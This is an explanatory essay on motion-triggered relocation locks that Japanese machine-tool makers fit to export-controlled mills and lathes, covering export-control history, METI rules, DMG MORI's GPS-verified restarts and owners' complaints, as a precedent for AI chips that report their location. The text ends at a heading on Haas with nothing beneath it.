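# Machine tools that lock when moved, as a precedent for AI chips that report their location

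## Why precision machine tools are export-controlled

A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a mill or lathe, that shapes metal or other solid material by removing some of it. Factories use machine tools to make engines, medical implants, moulds and parts for other machines. The most precise ones can also make weapons parts, so many industrial countries require companies to get a licence before exporting them. The licence covers the shipment, but it is harder to control what happens to the machine afterwards. Since 2001 some makers have fitted a relocation lock, a device that detects when the machine has been moved and keeps it from running until the vendor authorizes a restart. Governments that restrict AI chip exports now face much the same problem, and they can draw on some twenty-five years of experience with these locks.

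### What a fifth axis adds

In computer numerical control (CNC), software turns the drawing of a part into a program of positions and speeds, and a dedicated computer drives the machine's motors to match. Each direction in which the machine can move the cutter or the workpiece is called an axis. A basic mill has three straight axes: left and right, forward and back, and up and down. A five-axis machine adds two rotary axes, so the cutter and the workpiece can also tilt and turn around each other (Watts, Bolton and Miller, *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools*, study for the US Commerce Department, 2009).

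Export rules count only the axes that can move at the same time under "contouring control", in which the controller keeps adjusting the speed along each axis relative to the others so that the cutter follows a curve.

Five-axis machines are useful for parts such as turbine blades, whose surface twists from root to tip, so the cutter has to keep changing its angle. On a machine with fewer axes, the operator has to stop and reposition the blade to reach each part of the surface, and each repositioning can introduce error. A five-axis machine can cut the whole blade in one go. This advantage also attracts buyers well outside aerospace. Watts and colleagues found export licence applications for machines to make cattle insemination equipment and moulds for shoe soles.

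The same ability has military uses. Watts and colleagues cite a US Defense Department list that includes making quiet submarine propellers, compressor blades, small gyroscope parts and nuclear weapons. King's College London's case study *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* (2015) adds metal components for uranium-enrichment centrifuges, parts for ballistic missiles and the hemispheres of fissile material in a basic nuclear bomb. The program and the tooling determine a part's shape, and the owner can change both, so inspecting an idle machine reveals little about what it made earlier.

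### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

During the cold war the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through COCOM, a Paris committee of 16 countries. The committee aimed to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union, according to a US government statement held by the Reagan Library (1987). COCOM's rules barred the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes to the Soviet bloc.

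Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold such machines to the Soviet Union despite export controls. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), a Soviet trade organization with KGB links bought four nine-axis milling machines from the company in April 1981 for $17.4 million. Each stood two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a ship's propeller nine metres across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the controllers and software. In 1983, Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines, passed off as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million.

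Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg both had their governments' permission to export. Toshiba Machine described its product as a simpler two-axis model for a civilian electric power facility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg said its controllers were for that model. The machines actually had nine axes and went to the Baltic factory in Leningrad, to cut smoother and therefore quieter submarine propellers.

When the affair became public in 1987, Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The extent of the harm from the sale is uncertain. King's College London reports claims of damage to the US Navy ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion. US officials also contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Norwegian police found that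 French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

According to a document in the CIA's files (1987), Japan and Norway tightened their export laws afterwards. A relocation lock would not have helped here, because the sellers lied about the machines before exporting them, and the machines did not need to be moved again.

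### The control lists and the six-micrometre threshold

COCOM closed in 1994, and two looser groups of governments now agree on which machine tools need an export licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers goods that could help a nuclear weapons programme. The NSG drew up its dual-use list in 1992, after a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty used unlisted industrial goods in a secret weapons programme. Its guidelines are not legally binding. Participating governments apply them through national legislation, and each decides alone on the applications it receives, as the group explains in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

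The main export-control threshold for milling machines is a positioning accuracy of 6 micrometres, about a seventeenth of the thickness of a sheet of office paper. Positioning accuracy is how far a slide's real position may stray from the position the program ordered. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) sets out the test. A tester moves the slide step by step from one end of its travel to the other and measures where it stops. The measuring equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the machine, so a machine at the threshold needs equipment accurate to 1.5 micrometres. The machine and instruments must also have stood at the same temperature for 12 hours, because each degree of warming lengthens a metre of steel by about 11 or 12 micrometres, roughly twice the threshold.

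Suppose a maker tests five machines of one three-axis model, as the guidelines allow, and their average accuracy on one axis is 5 micrometres. The whole model is then on the export-control list. At 7 micrometres it is not, though the maker should confirm the figure every 18 months. A model with five axes that can move simultaneously is on the list whatever its accuracy, except for some large, imprecise machines.

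The Wassenaar list uses a different measure, repeatability, which is how closely a slide returns to the same point when it approaches from the same direction. In 2009 the list covered any mill that could move five axes at once, however precise it was. Watts and colleagues recommended adding an accuracy test, because China and Taiwan already built five-axis machines as accurate as American ones. The Wassenaar entry in the UK government's *Dual-Use List* (2025) now has such a test. It covers a five-axis mill if an axis shorter than one metre repeats to within 0.9 micrometres, with looser limits for longer axes. The separate NSG entry in the same British list still covers five-axis mills whatever their precision, which limits how many machines the change freed.

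These numbers become legally binding through national law. Japan's *Ministerial Order Specifying Goods and Technologies* (1991, since amended), issued by the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, uses the same figure of 0.006 millimetres. Adoption can take time. The European Union's 2025 update included Wassenaar changes from December 2024 and NSG changes from July 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

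Countries differ more in how they license exports than in which products they control. Watts and colleagues report that the US Commerce Department handled 217 applications for five-axis mills and grinders between 2001 and 2007. It approved 184, returned 30 without a decision and refused three because of sanctions or the risk of diversion, meaning that a controlled product reaches a user, place or purpose its export authorization does not allow. Applications took 70 days on average, and those for China took about three and a half months. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) decides alone and without a deadline. According to the US Embassy Tokyo's *Meti Export Controls Shares Nonpaper On Wassenaar* (2008), METI told American diplomats that exporters with a registered compliance programme could get a bulk licence, which covers many shipments to certain destinations with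 no limit on quantity.

### What buyers of Japanese machines promise

Licensing officers cannot follow a machine after it is exported, so the system relies on promises. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines, a government should obtain a statement from the organization that will operate the machine, saying what it will be used for and where. If the machine is going to a country that does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also secure the right to consent to any later transfer to a third country.

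Buyers of Japanese machines make their promises to METI in one of three documents, which the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association describes in *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024). A user who signs a Statement of Assurance promises not to export the machine, and to consult the supplier first if an export becomes unavoidable. A Letter of Assurance requires the user to consult the supplier before selling, exporting or relocating the machine. An End-Use Certificate has the same rule on exports as the Statement of Assurance and adds a procedure for resale, in which the seller explains the commitments to the new buyer and obtains two signed copies of a new certificate, made out to the seller. Each side keeps one copy.

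The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association tells users that their promises last until they sell the machine to a third party or scrap it. Its guidance for dealers, *For local subsidiaries and local trading companies* (2024), says the promises last until the end user "uses up or scraps" the machine, and does not mention a sale as an end point. Under the version given to users, a sale ends the first owner's commitment, and control then depends on whether that owner collected a new certificate from the next one.

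The penalties for breaking a promise are commercial. METI may block the user from buying another new Japanese machine, and the user may lose service on other machines, including those unrelated to the breach. METI may also ask the Japanese exporter to stop doing business with the dealer. These penalties are a serious threat to a factory that runs on Japanese equipment and wants more of it, but they matter much less to a firm that is closing down and selling its machines, or to a trader who never planned to buy from Japan again.

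### Horkos and the risk of resale

Horkos, a toolmaker in Hiroshima Prefecture with about 665 employees, evaded export controls by labelling its machines as less capable models that needed no licence. Police raided the company in July 2008. According to a figure from Japan's trade ministry, METI, reported by King's College London, Horkos had exported around 650 machining centres (self-contained CNC machines) and other machine tools without a licence since 2000. The machines went to 16 countries.

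The criminal case was narrower and concerned falsified customs declarations for 16 machining centres, shipped in 2004 and 2006 to companies in South Korea and China, according to World Nuclear News' *Japanese toolmaker accused of illegal exports*. The buyers were carmakers. One reason the employees reportedly gave was that "it takes a long time to obtain the approval". In July 2009 a court found three employees and one former employee guilty and sentenced them to between one and two years in prison. Horkos paid a ¥47 million fine, and METI stopped all the company's exports for five months.

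The buyers made cars, but the police were worried about resale. Lewis (2008), in *Japnese Bust Export Violator*, quotes a news report in which the police called the South Korean buyer an ordinary company with no part in weapons development, but said that it might have resold the tools. The BBC reported a police suggestion that the tools could have reached North Korea or the Middle East. Lewis thought this sounded like speculation, and it may well have been, since none of these accounts mentions anyone finding a Horkos machine in a weapons plant. But by avoiding the licence, Horkos had prevented METI from judging that risk itself.

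There is firmer evidence of resale in the related trade in precision measuring machines. Mitutoyo, a Japanese manufacturer, had written software that made its machines seem less accurate than they were, so that they appeared exempt from export licensing. Toki and Lieggi (2008) trace two of its machines, which it sold to a Malaysian firm through its Singapore subsidiary in 2001. An associate of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani who ran a black market in nuclear technology, then moved them through Dubai to Libya. International inspectors did not find them until 2003 and 2004, at Libyan nuclear sites.

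### After the sale

Before granting an export licence, officials look at the buyer, the stated use and the address, and judge how likely the machine is to end up somewhere else. They do this only once, before shipment, but the machine may stay in use for decades and pass through several owners, some of whom did not exist at the time of the check. The NSG list covers second-hand machines as well as new ones, so a later export still needs a licence wherever local law follows the list. However, an owner who intends to divert a machine will not apply for one. A sale within the buyer's country is not an export, and the supplier learns of it only if the seller keeps the promise to ask.

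Relocation locks are meant to address this gap. Watts and colleagues report that by 2009 Mori Seiki, Yamazaki Mazak, Matsuura, Okuma and Citizen had all installed devices that disable a machine if someone moves it from where it was installed. In effect, such a device enforces the duty in METI's Letter of Assurance to consult the supplier before a move, because a moved machine will not run until the supplier agrees. Watts and colleagues wanted the US government to encourage such features, partly because they could make it easier for officials to approve sales to sensitive destinations. A lock does not stop a maker from lying on the customs form, as Horkos did, or a buyer from making missile parts at the declared address.

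Export controls on AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, have the same gap. A government decides on the licence before the chips ship, but the chips work for years afterwards, and a buyer can resell them or send them across a border without the maker's knowledge. They are also far easier to carry than a machine tool that weighs several tonnes, which is one reason for proposals that they report their location.

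## The restart codes of Citizen and Mazak

Citizen, a Japanese maker of small lathes, built the earliest documented relocation locks. It fitted them in 2001 to machines bound for Asian countries and made them standard on all its new machines in April 2007. *Machine Tools as WMDs*, by Vernyi, the editor of the trade magazine American Machinist, gives both dates. In December 2007 Yamazaki Mazak, a Japanese maker with a factory in Kentucky, announced a lock on every machine it built. Citizen's lock had already been standard for eight months, but Aerospace Manufacturing and Design reported that Mazak called its own an industry first.

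### How a moved machine gets running again

A new Mazak machine with a lock does not run until someone enters a passcode from the company. It needs another one after every move, according to IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance* (2007). If a factory moves the machine to a new building, the movement trips a detector and the machine will not restart. The owner then has to ask Mazak for a new unlock code, which American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* describes as freeing the machine for re-use.

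METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2010), a notice on machines exported with these locks, gives the clearest account of what should happen at the vendor's end. The manufacturer keeps control of the codes. When an owner asks for one, the manufacturer must get the agreement of the exporter, which may be a separate trading company, before releasing it. The exporter first checks whether the owner has broken the promises it made when it bought the machine.

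Mazak's code changes with each move. Otherwise, an owner could write it down and sell it with the machine. The machine doesn't need to be online to restart, since a person can pass on the code by telephone.

### Across the workshop or across a border

A motion sensor detects shaking, tilting or lifting, but not where the machine ends up. A forklift raises a lathe the same way whether the machine is going to the other end of the workshop or onto a lorry bound for the border.

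Without satellite positioning or some other outside reference, a device can establish that a machine has moved but very little else. In principle it could work out how far it had travelled by adding up acceleration over time to get speed, then adding up speed to get distance, but small errors grow fast. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration puts the estimated position off by ½*at*² after a time *t*. With an error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the estimate is off by 18 metres after a minute and about 65 kilometres after an hour, and a sea voyage takes weeks.

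The lock stops the machine after any move, and only someone at the vendor can judge whether the move was acceptable. Vernyi wrote that moving a Mazak across the plant would be "no big deal" and moving it to Pyongyang "a different story", but the lock stops the machine in both cases. METI's notice requires the manufacturer to guarantee, at a minimum, that the device will detect a move off the floor where the machine first stood, including a move to another storey of the same building.

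The trade press did not report how Mazak would confirm a machine's new address. An owner who has shipped a lathe to a forbidden country can call the vendor and claim that it is in the building next door. One remedy is to have a trusted person enter the code at the machine, as some Japanese exporters had to do under a later rule. In CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a request to METI from a foundation whose committees bring together exporters, companies without a local service network complained that limits on who could enter the password forced them to send staff from Japan. A visit is much better evidence of location than a telephone call, but the vendor has to pay for it, and the owner cannot use the machine until the technician arrives.

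### Mazak's policy of no exceptions

Brian Papke, the president of Mazak's American company, announced the lock on 5 December 2007 at a conference in Florence, Kentucky. He conceded that "some potential customers may be reluctant to buy our machines" but said Mazak believed it was doing the right thing. The initiative had come from Tomohisa Yamazaki, the parent company's president, and it applied to all machines.

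According to Vernyi's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, Papke also accepted that Mazak might lose some business and that buyers might worry about resale value. The worry about resale is reasonable, because a second-hand buyer cannot use the machine until Mazak supplies a code. Part of the machine's value therefore depends on a company outside the sale. If Mazak were slow to answer, or wanted to favour sales of new machines, the owner could do little about it.

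Mazak did not exempt trusted customers from the locks. Vernyi imagined a dealer offering a legitimate manufacturer in Eastern Europe a 25 per cent premium for a machine, no questions asked, on behalf of a client in Iran. That manufacturer would have passed any check at the time of the original sale. If Mazak had left the locks off machines sold to customers like this one, those machines would have become the obvious ones for smugglers to buy. A uniform policy also meant that Mazak did not have to tell some customers it trusted them less than others.

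Vernyi applauded both companies for going "beyond the letter of the law" and thought that Mazak would probably gain in the long run as others followed. This is weak evidence of what customers would accept, because Vernyi was not buying a machine and none of the trade reports quoted a customer or gave sales figures. Vernyi went too far in writing that advanced machines now could not be moved to Pyongyang or Tehran and used there. That is true only if nobody disables the lock or deceives the vendor.

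### From praise to a licence condition

METI did not require the locks when Citizen and Mazak adopted them. In March 2007, after a run of suspected export violations, it issued a notice titled *厳正な輸出管理の実施について*. METI had carried out 116 on-site inspections the year before and was pressing companies to tighten their controls. METI wrote that some machine-tool companies had begun to introduce devices that detect relocation, and took this as a sign of a positive attitude. It asked all exporters to prevent unauthorized moves but let them choose the method.

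In November 2009, METI began to let the buyer of a machine with a lock sign a Letter of Assurance that did not require the exporter's consent for moves within the country, provided that the ownership and the right to use the machine did not change (*輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について（お知らせ）*, 2009). The 2010 notice replaced this one and kept the concession.

The concession eased a burden on exporters. Takano (2010), in a talk on the problems of relocation (*再移転をめぐる諸問題*), described that burden from the position of one exporter, the trading company Mitsui Bussan Electronics. Staff had to spend time and money visiting customers to check that machines had not moved, which Takano thought practically impossible for some small firms. Checking was even harder when the customer had since switched to another trading company. If a factory rearranged its floor without asking, the exporter had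 to resolve the matter with METI afterwards. With a lock, the exporter could wait to check until the owner asked for a code. The owner then needed the exporter's agreement to restart the machine rather than to move it.

The 2009 concession soon lost most of its value. METI's *輸出許可・役務取引許可・特定記録媒体等輸出等許可申請に係る提出書類及び注意事項等について* (2012), which merged 13 notices into one, required a buyer whom the exporter had named as the end user to get consent only for sending the machine to another country. Such a buyer could move a new machine within the country without asking, whether or not it had a lock.

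Older machines stayed under the older promises. CISTEC's *誓約書制度見直しに関する要望等* (2015) includes a July 2014 count of 10,844 cases at 21 companies that might still need switching to the new terms. About half the cases were in China. A single factory could have machines under both sets of terms. One exporter's largest customer in Thailand had 48 controlled items, 35 of them under the old terms. CISTEC warned that such customers could break a promise by mistake. METI's notice, as amended by December 2020, lets exporters convert many old promises to the new terms by filing a list, if the end user and location have not changed and the use is still civilian.

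METI did make the lock compulsory for one kind of export, the stock sale, in which a dealer abroad imports a machine before finding a customer. Officials deciding on the licence for such a sale have no end user to examine. In March 2014 METI added an entry to the questions and answers on its website that made a lock a condition of stock sales of controlled machines to a large group of destinations. When the dealer delivers the machine, the move should trip the detector, giving the vendor a chance to check the buyer.

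In its request of February 2015, CISTEC explained that the rule had opposite effects in different markets. It opened stock sales to China and India, which CISTEC called reasonable, but it newly restricted dealers in other countries, who had been able to hold stock without locks. CISTEC asked METI to exempt Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand, Taiwan, the Philippines, Vietnam and Malaysia. By CISTEC's account, METI made the rule because buyers of stock machines kept breaking their promises. CISTEC replied that METI should penalize the dealers responsible and not burden the honest ones.

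Its members also complained about cost. One said in a survey that a lock would leave small lathes unable to compete on price, and CISTEC argued that Japanese makers already had heavier obligations after export than their Western rivals. The claim about lathes is doubtful, since Citizen had voluntarily made the lock standard in 2007. A maker of cheaper lathes, or one with no service staff abroad, may well have found a lock harder to provide.

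Anyone who cites the locks as a precedent therefore has to say which of these arrangements they mean. Citizen and Mazak showed that a company may impose a lock on its own customers without being told to. The 2014 rule is closer to a government mandate. Exporters accepted it where it let them sell to a new market, but opposed it where it restricted what they were already free to do.

### Machines that move anyway

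Owners have continued to move machines without permission. In *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (October 2021), the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) and CISTEC acknowledged that machine tools accounted for almost all breaches of buyers' promises to METI. They asked the ministry to treat locked machines more leniently.

They argued that a machine that cannot cut metal cannot make weapons parts. If an owner had moved, sold or exported a machine without consent but the lock had kept it from running, they wanted METI to treat the case as a late request for consent, not a breach. METI would also not give the exporter its usual instructions to put things right. As proof, the exporter would send three photographs of the whole machine with its control panel, the state of the lock, and the serial number.

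The reasoning is sound as long as the lock works. But a photograph shows the machine on only one day, and an owner who later disabled the lock could run the machine somewhere no one had approved. The two bodies also reminded METI of its 2007 praise and asked for "concrete" incentives in how it ran the controls. Fourteen years after that praise, makers evidently still felt they got too little in return for fitting the device.

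### The warning on the machine

Locks are now common enough that the industry has a standard warning about them. JMTBA's *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024), a notice to users, shows a plaque that a buyer may find on the machine. The plaque states that a "relocation detection system" will stop the machine if someone moves it or if it vibrates too much, and that the owner should contact the service office before moving it. A hard knock could therefore, in principle, lock a machine that has not been moved.

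JMTBA does not say how many machines have the device, but not all of them do. The same notice shows another plaque, with a request that owners report a resale or an export but no mention of a lock. Owners of both kinds of machine get much the same instruction, to consult the supplier first, or the manufacturer if they cannot reach the supplier. However, an owner who ignores the plaque about the lock risks having a machine that will not run.

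JMTBA also lists occasions when an owner might not think of export controls, such as a merger, a bankruptcy, scrapping the machine, evacuating it from a natural disaster, or an order from the owner's own government to move it or hand it over. JMTBA asks the owner to consult the supplier in these cases too. If the machine has a lock, a government that takes it will need a code from a company in Japan before it can use the machine.

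## DMG MORI's location checks and its customers' complaints

DMG MORI, the Japanese group formerly called Mori Seiki, has fitted relocation locks since 2006, a year before Mazak announced its own. It sends an employee to check where the machine is, whereas a vendor that gives out unlock codes by telephone has to rely on the caller to say where it is. DMG MORI's restart procedure uses a GPS reading as well as a code.

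### Two readings that must agree

*Export Control*, a page on DMG MORI's website, describes how the company checks a machine's location. Staff responsible for export control first register the coordinates of the machine's planned site and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a GPS reading at the site and confirms that it matches the registered coordinates. The machine can run only after this check, and it stays off if someone has moved it without permission.

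The second reading shows where the machine has arrived, which a motion sensor cannot do. The address is approved by staff who know who will be there, not by the employee who visits the site. A smuggler would need help from both the staff and the employee, or a way to falsify the reading, to get a machine running at a forbidden site.

DMG MORI says it aims to prevent military use of machines that change hands through an unauthorized sale or a bankruptcy. But in *2023年12月11日テレビ東京「日経ニュース プラス９」の内容について* (2023), a reply to a television programme, the company wrote that owners must notify it in advance even when they move a machine within their own factory. It also wrote that the system takes a great deal of staff time and effort in addition to the device itself.

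### GPS inside a factory

*Electronic Equipment, and Restriction Removal Method* (Nakamachi, Ono and colleagues, 2011), a US patent application from Mori Seiki, describes a problem with an earlier design that built a GPS receiver into the machine. GPS signals are weak, and a factory's roof and walls often block them, so the receiver would be useless for most of the machine's life. The application proposes putting the receiver in a dongle, a small plug-in device that a service engineer carries. DMG MORI's present equipment may differ from this design, but the application shows what problems the company was trying to solve.

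Before the visit, an official with enough authority approves a record on the vendor's server. The record holds the planned coordinates, a tolerance of about one kilometre, a window of about three days, and identification numbers for the machine, its processor board and its network card. The engineer loads the record onto a laptop, plugs in the dongle and goes to the car park or the roof, where the receiver has a clear view of the sky.

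If the position and date match the record, the laptop passes the machine's identity to the dongle. The engineer then has about five to ten minutes to go back inside and plug the dongle into the machine. If the time runs out, the dongle deletes the data and the engineer has to start again outdoors. Once plugged in, the dongle compares the identity it received with the one stored in the machine, and releases the lock if they match. Afterwards the laptop sends the vendor a log of which machine restarted, where and when.

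Nakamachi and colleagues worried about dishonest service staff as well as dishonest owners. Under an older scheme, an engineer could request a code over the internet and use it on a machine at another site. The countdown limits how far away that site can be. If an engineer takes a valid reading and then drives at 60 kilometres an hour, the dongle is 10 kilometres away after ten minutes. With the one-kilometre tolerance, the machine can be at most about 11 kilometres from the approved address. A machine could still be sold secretly to a nearby factory, or perhaps exported from a border town, but one on another continent would stay locked.

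The application includes stricter versions. In one, the dongle estimates how far it has travelled since the reading. In another, it compares the weather at the time of the reading with the weather shortly before the engineer plugs it in.

A false satellite signal is harder to guard against. Civilian GPS broadcasts carry no proof of their origin, so a transmitter near the dongle can imitate the satellites and produce a false position. Nakamachi and colleagues proposed encrypting the dongle's communications and sealing its components in resin, which makes tampering harder but doesn't help against a false broadcast. An honest engineer would still be hard to fool, because they would know which country they had travelled to, but a dishonest engineer with a transmitter might succeed. Since the visit itself protects the vendor from the owner, the GPS reading mainly protects it from dishonesty among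 its own staff.

DMG MORI checks a machine's location only when someone wants to restart it after it has locked. Between visits, the lock depends on a vibration sensor, which an earthquake can also trip. If an owner disables the sensor, the machine never locks and nobody comes to check where it is. The machine in this design also has no GPS receiver of its own, so it cannot report its location. If a thief takes it abroad, it will not run, but DMG MORI will not know where it is.

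### Inferring the country from an internet address

Another US patent application, *Numerical Control Device* (2016), number US20160116901A1, describes a check that needs neither a GPS receiver nor a visit. The machines in a factory usually reach the internet through a router and share its public address. Each country has its own ranges of these addresses. When a machine starts, its control computer gets the public address from the router, looks up which country it belongs to and compares that with the permitted country in its memory. If they match, the machine unlocks.

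This would remove much of the nuisance of a motion sensor, because an owner could move a machine across the workshop or to another city without calling anyone. Under an earlier proposal to identify the nearest mobile-phone mast, a machine would stop whenever reception was poor, and the owner would have to ask the manufacturer for a password each time. This method avoids that problem.

A second version of the invention disables only the high-accuracy functions, so the machine can still do less precise work if it is in the wrong country or the operator doesn't connect it to the internet. The applicant also had in mind buyers who import a machine too imprecise to need restricting and then upgrade it. In a forbidden country, the control computer would not run the high-accuracy functions that such an upgrade needs.

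But an internet address is much weaker proof of location than a visit. It shows where a connection joins the public internet, and an owner can route that connection through another country. In this design the control computer also gets the address from the factory's router, which the owner controls, so a determined smuggler could set the router to give a false address. The check also would not detect a sale to a weapons maker in the same country. It might catch a careless exporter at very little cost, but DMG MORI's procedure is far harder to defeat.

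### The mills that would not restart

Around the start of 2014, an owner of Mori Seiki mills complained on Practical Machinist, a forum for machinists, that the mills would not run after being moved. The thread was called "Mori/Ellison gyroscope unlocking". Most people heard about the complaint from Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* (2014) and the sites that picked up its story. According to Boing Boing, the mill was an NV5000 that the owner had bought outright, and getting permission to move one could take a month.

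Other details are less certain. According to a Russian site's summary, repeated in the blog post *High precision machines cannot move without the permission of the manufacturer* (2017), the company bought eight of these mills and soon moved them to another plant. A forum comment under *North Korea owes its nukes to the amazing, flexible CNC mill* also mentions eight machines and a month's wait. If that is right, the company stood to lose the equivalent of eight months' production from one mill.

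A participant in a thread on EEVblog, an electronics forum, said the owner had not known that a machine would need a code after being moved. According to the blog post, the manufacturer blamed a new American law. Several forum commenters blamed ITAR, the US rules on arms exports. This was probably a misunderstanding, because the US Commerce Department licenses exports of such mills under separate rules, and Japanese makers had introduced the locks themselves.

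Much of the anger was about ownership. Boing Boing objected that a workshop could not rearrange its own equipment without asking the manufacturer. In the Techdirt article *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products*, Moody compared the lock to digital rights management (DRM), the technical restrictions that publishers put on films and software, and expected the falling cost of GPS to bring similar locks to other products. A Boing Boing commenter suggested that every owner ask for an unlock code every day until the manufacturers tired of answering.

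One participant in Boing Boing's forum said their shop had changed premises twice and was always altering its layout, with one cracked coolant tank as the only damage. They were replying to commenters who assumed that people rarely move such heavy machines. Even a quick unlocking service would regularly interrupt work at a shop that moves its machines this often.

tesla500 (2014), in *High end CNC machines lock down when moved*, the EEVblog thread, was more concerned about the long term. If the manufacturer went out of business, or simply took a dislike to the owner, the machine would become worthless as soon as it moved. This is a reasonable fear, since machine tools can outlast the companies that make them. A commenter on Techdirt had worked on machines 20 to 30 years old whose control systems came from firms that no longer existed. Another answered that if the manufacturer failed, the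 first broken component would turn the machine into scrap anyway. But an independent repairer may be able to replace a broken part, whereas only the vendor can issue the code.

The commenter who mentioned the eight machines suggested that hobbyists with a locked second-hand machine replace the controller, and thought the result would be worse but probably good enough. If so, a smuggler could do the same and accept some loss of performance. An EEVblog member, nctnico, asserted that machines with hacked motion sensors were already in forbidden countries, but gave no example. In *Vertical machining centre NV5000 α1B/50*, Ukraine's military intelligence agency (GUR) does list an NV5000-series mill among equipment for aircraft factories, but the entry gives no year of production and does not mention a lock.

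### What the vendor's defenders replied

The month-long delay may have been the fault of one service company. A commenter on Boing Boing who had followed the original thread wrote that the owner had a contract with a "terrible service company", and that a representative of the manufacturer had quickly offered to sort the problem out. If so, a competent vendor could avoid most of the downtime, but the owner could not take the job to a competitor.

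Another commenter, who had repaired such machines for 20 years, defended the lock as protection for the manufacturer. A machine needs recalibrating after a move, and an owner who damages it with a forklift may try to claim the repair under warranty. The lock plausibly helps vendors in this way, but that does not justify stopping the machine because, as someone pointed out on Techdirt, a warning that it needed servicing would be enough.

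Boing Boing also alleged that manufacturers were using the locks to help repossess machines from customers behind on lease payments. In the most detailed rebuttal, a commenter who was planning to buy a mill on credit said they had never seen a report of a lock being used that way and asked for evidence. The lock would also be a poor tool for repossession because it reacts only to movement, so a customer who stopped paying could keep using the machine where it was. It might still discourage a debtor from hiding or selling the machine, but nobody in these discussions gave an example.

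The same commenter said that DMG Mori Seiki, as the company was then called, fitted the lock only to its Japanese and German machines, not to those it built in the United States for American customers. This is plausible for the American machines, because a machine first sold in the country where it was built needs no export licence for that sale. But DMG MORI has since written that its German subsidiary did not begin fitting locks until 2021, so the commenter seems to have been wrong about the German machines and may also have been wrong about the American ones.

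The commenter also argued that competition would restrain the company, because customers would switch to Makino, Okuma, Fanuc, Brother, Citizen or Tornos if it used the lock to coerce them. However, Watts and colleagues had found by 2009 that Okuma and Citizen fitted similar devices, so a buyer who switched to either might still have had a machine with a lock. A vendor that was slow to issue codes could still lose customers to its competitors.

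### Would buyers go elsewhere?

Poorchava, a Polish member of EEVblog, said they would buy from someone else. A British member, mikeselectricstuff, thought the lock would not be a major problem if the vendor reactivated machines for free, by telephone or online, and allowed time for local moves. Another participant was disgusted by how readily people in the original Practical Machinist thread had accepted the security argument. This hints that machinists were more tolerant of the lock than electronics enthusiasts and technology writers were, but anonymous posts are not evidence of how many buyers held either view. Few of the objectors gave any sign that they were looking to buy such a mill.

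There is no good evidence of how the locks affected sales. Neither the company's statements nor the forum discussions include figures for how many customers chose another maker because of the lock, or for the discount that second-hand buyers demanded on a locked machine. Nobody in the 2014 dispute quoted the sales contract, so it is unclear whether the owner had agreed to the lock in writing without noticing or had never been told about it. A customer who bought a machine without knowing about the lock cannot be counted as having accepted it.

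DMG MORI has published one figure for lost business, which covers orders the company itself declined. In recent years, after its own screening, it has turned down about 100 orders a year, worth around 8 billion yen annually, or 80 million yen each on average. The company is therefore willing to give up revenue to avoid selling to doubtful buyers, but the figure isn't evidence that honest buyers tolerate the lock.

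The better evidence is that DMG MORI kept the lock and extended it. In November 2023 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, was using a machine apparently made by DMG MORI's German subsidiary. DMG MORI replied that it had no record of the academy as a customer. It supposed the machine dated from about 2010 or 2011 and someone had resold it illegally after a lawful export. In those years the Japanese company owned at most 15.3 per cent of the German one, and the German machines had no locks.

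By then DMG MORI was already adding locks to the German company's machines. It had started in 2021, included machines bound for China from April 2023, and was extending the locks to everything the German company produced from November 2023. DMG MORI said this went beyond what German and European law required. It rejected the television programme's suggestion that Nikkei's reporting had prompted the change.

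DMG MORI had 15 years' experience with the lock when it introduced it at its German factories, so the lock is very unlikely to have been driving away large numbers of customers. It could still have lost the company a modest number of sales. DMG MORI may have accepted that loss to avoid another machine turning up in a weapons laboratory, or to stay on good terms with METI.

Japanese makers also kept selling to China, where buyers had particular reason to expect such controls. According to an industry handbook cited in the 2023 reply, Japan exported 499 five-axis machines to China in 2022, all under licence. The reply does not give the number that had locks, and Chinese factories may have had few other sources of machines as good.

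The German machines could in principle provide a much better test. DMG MORI sold them first without locks and then with them, so comparing orders before and after might show whether customers minded. In April 2023, however, the same month it began fitting the locks, DMG MORI also tightened its screening of orders from China. A fall in Chinese orders after that date could therefore be due to either the locks or the stricter screening.

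## Haas and the control of authorization codes

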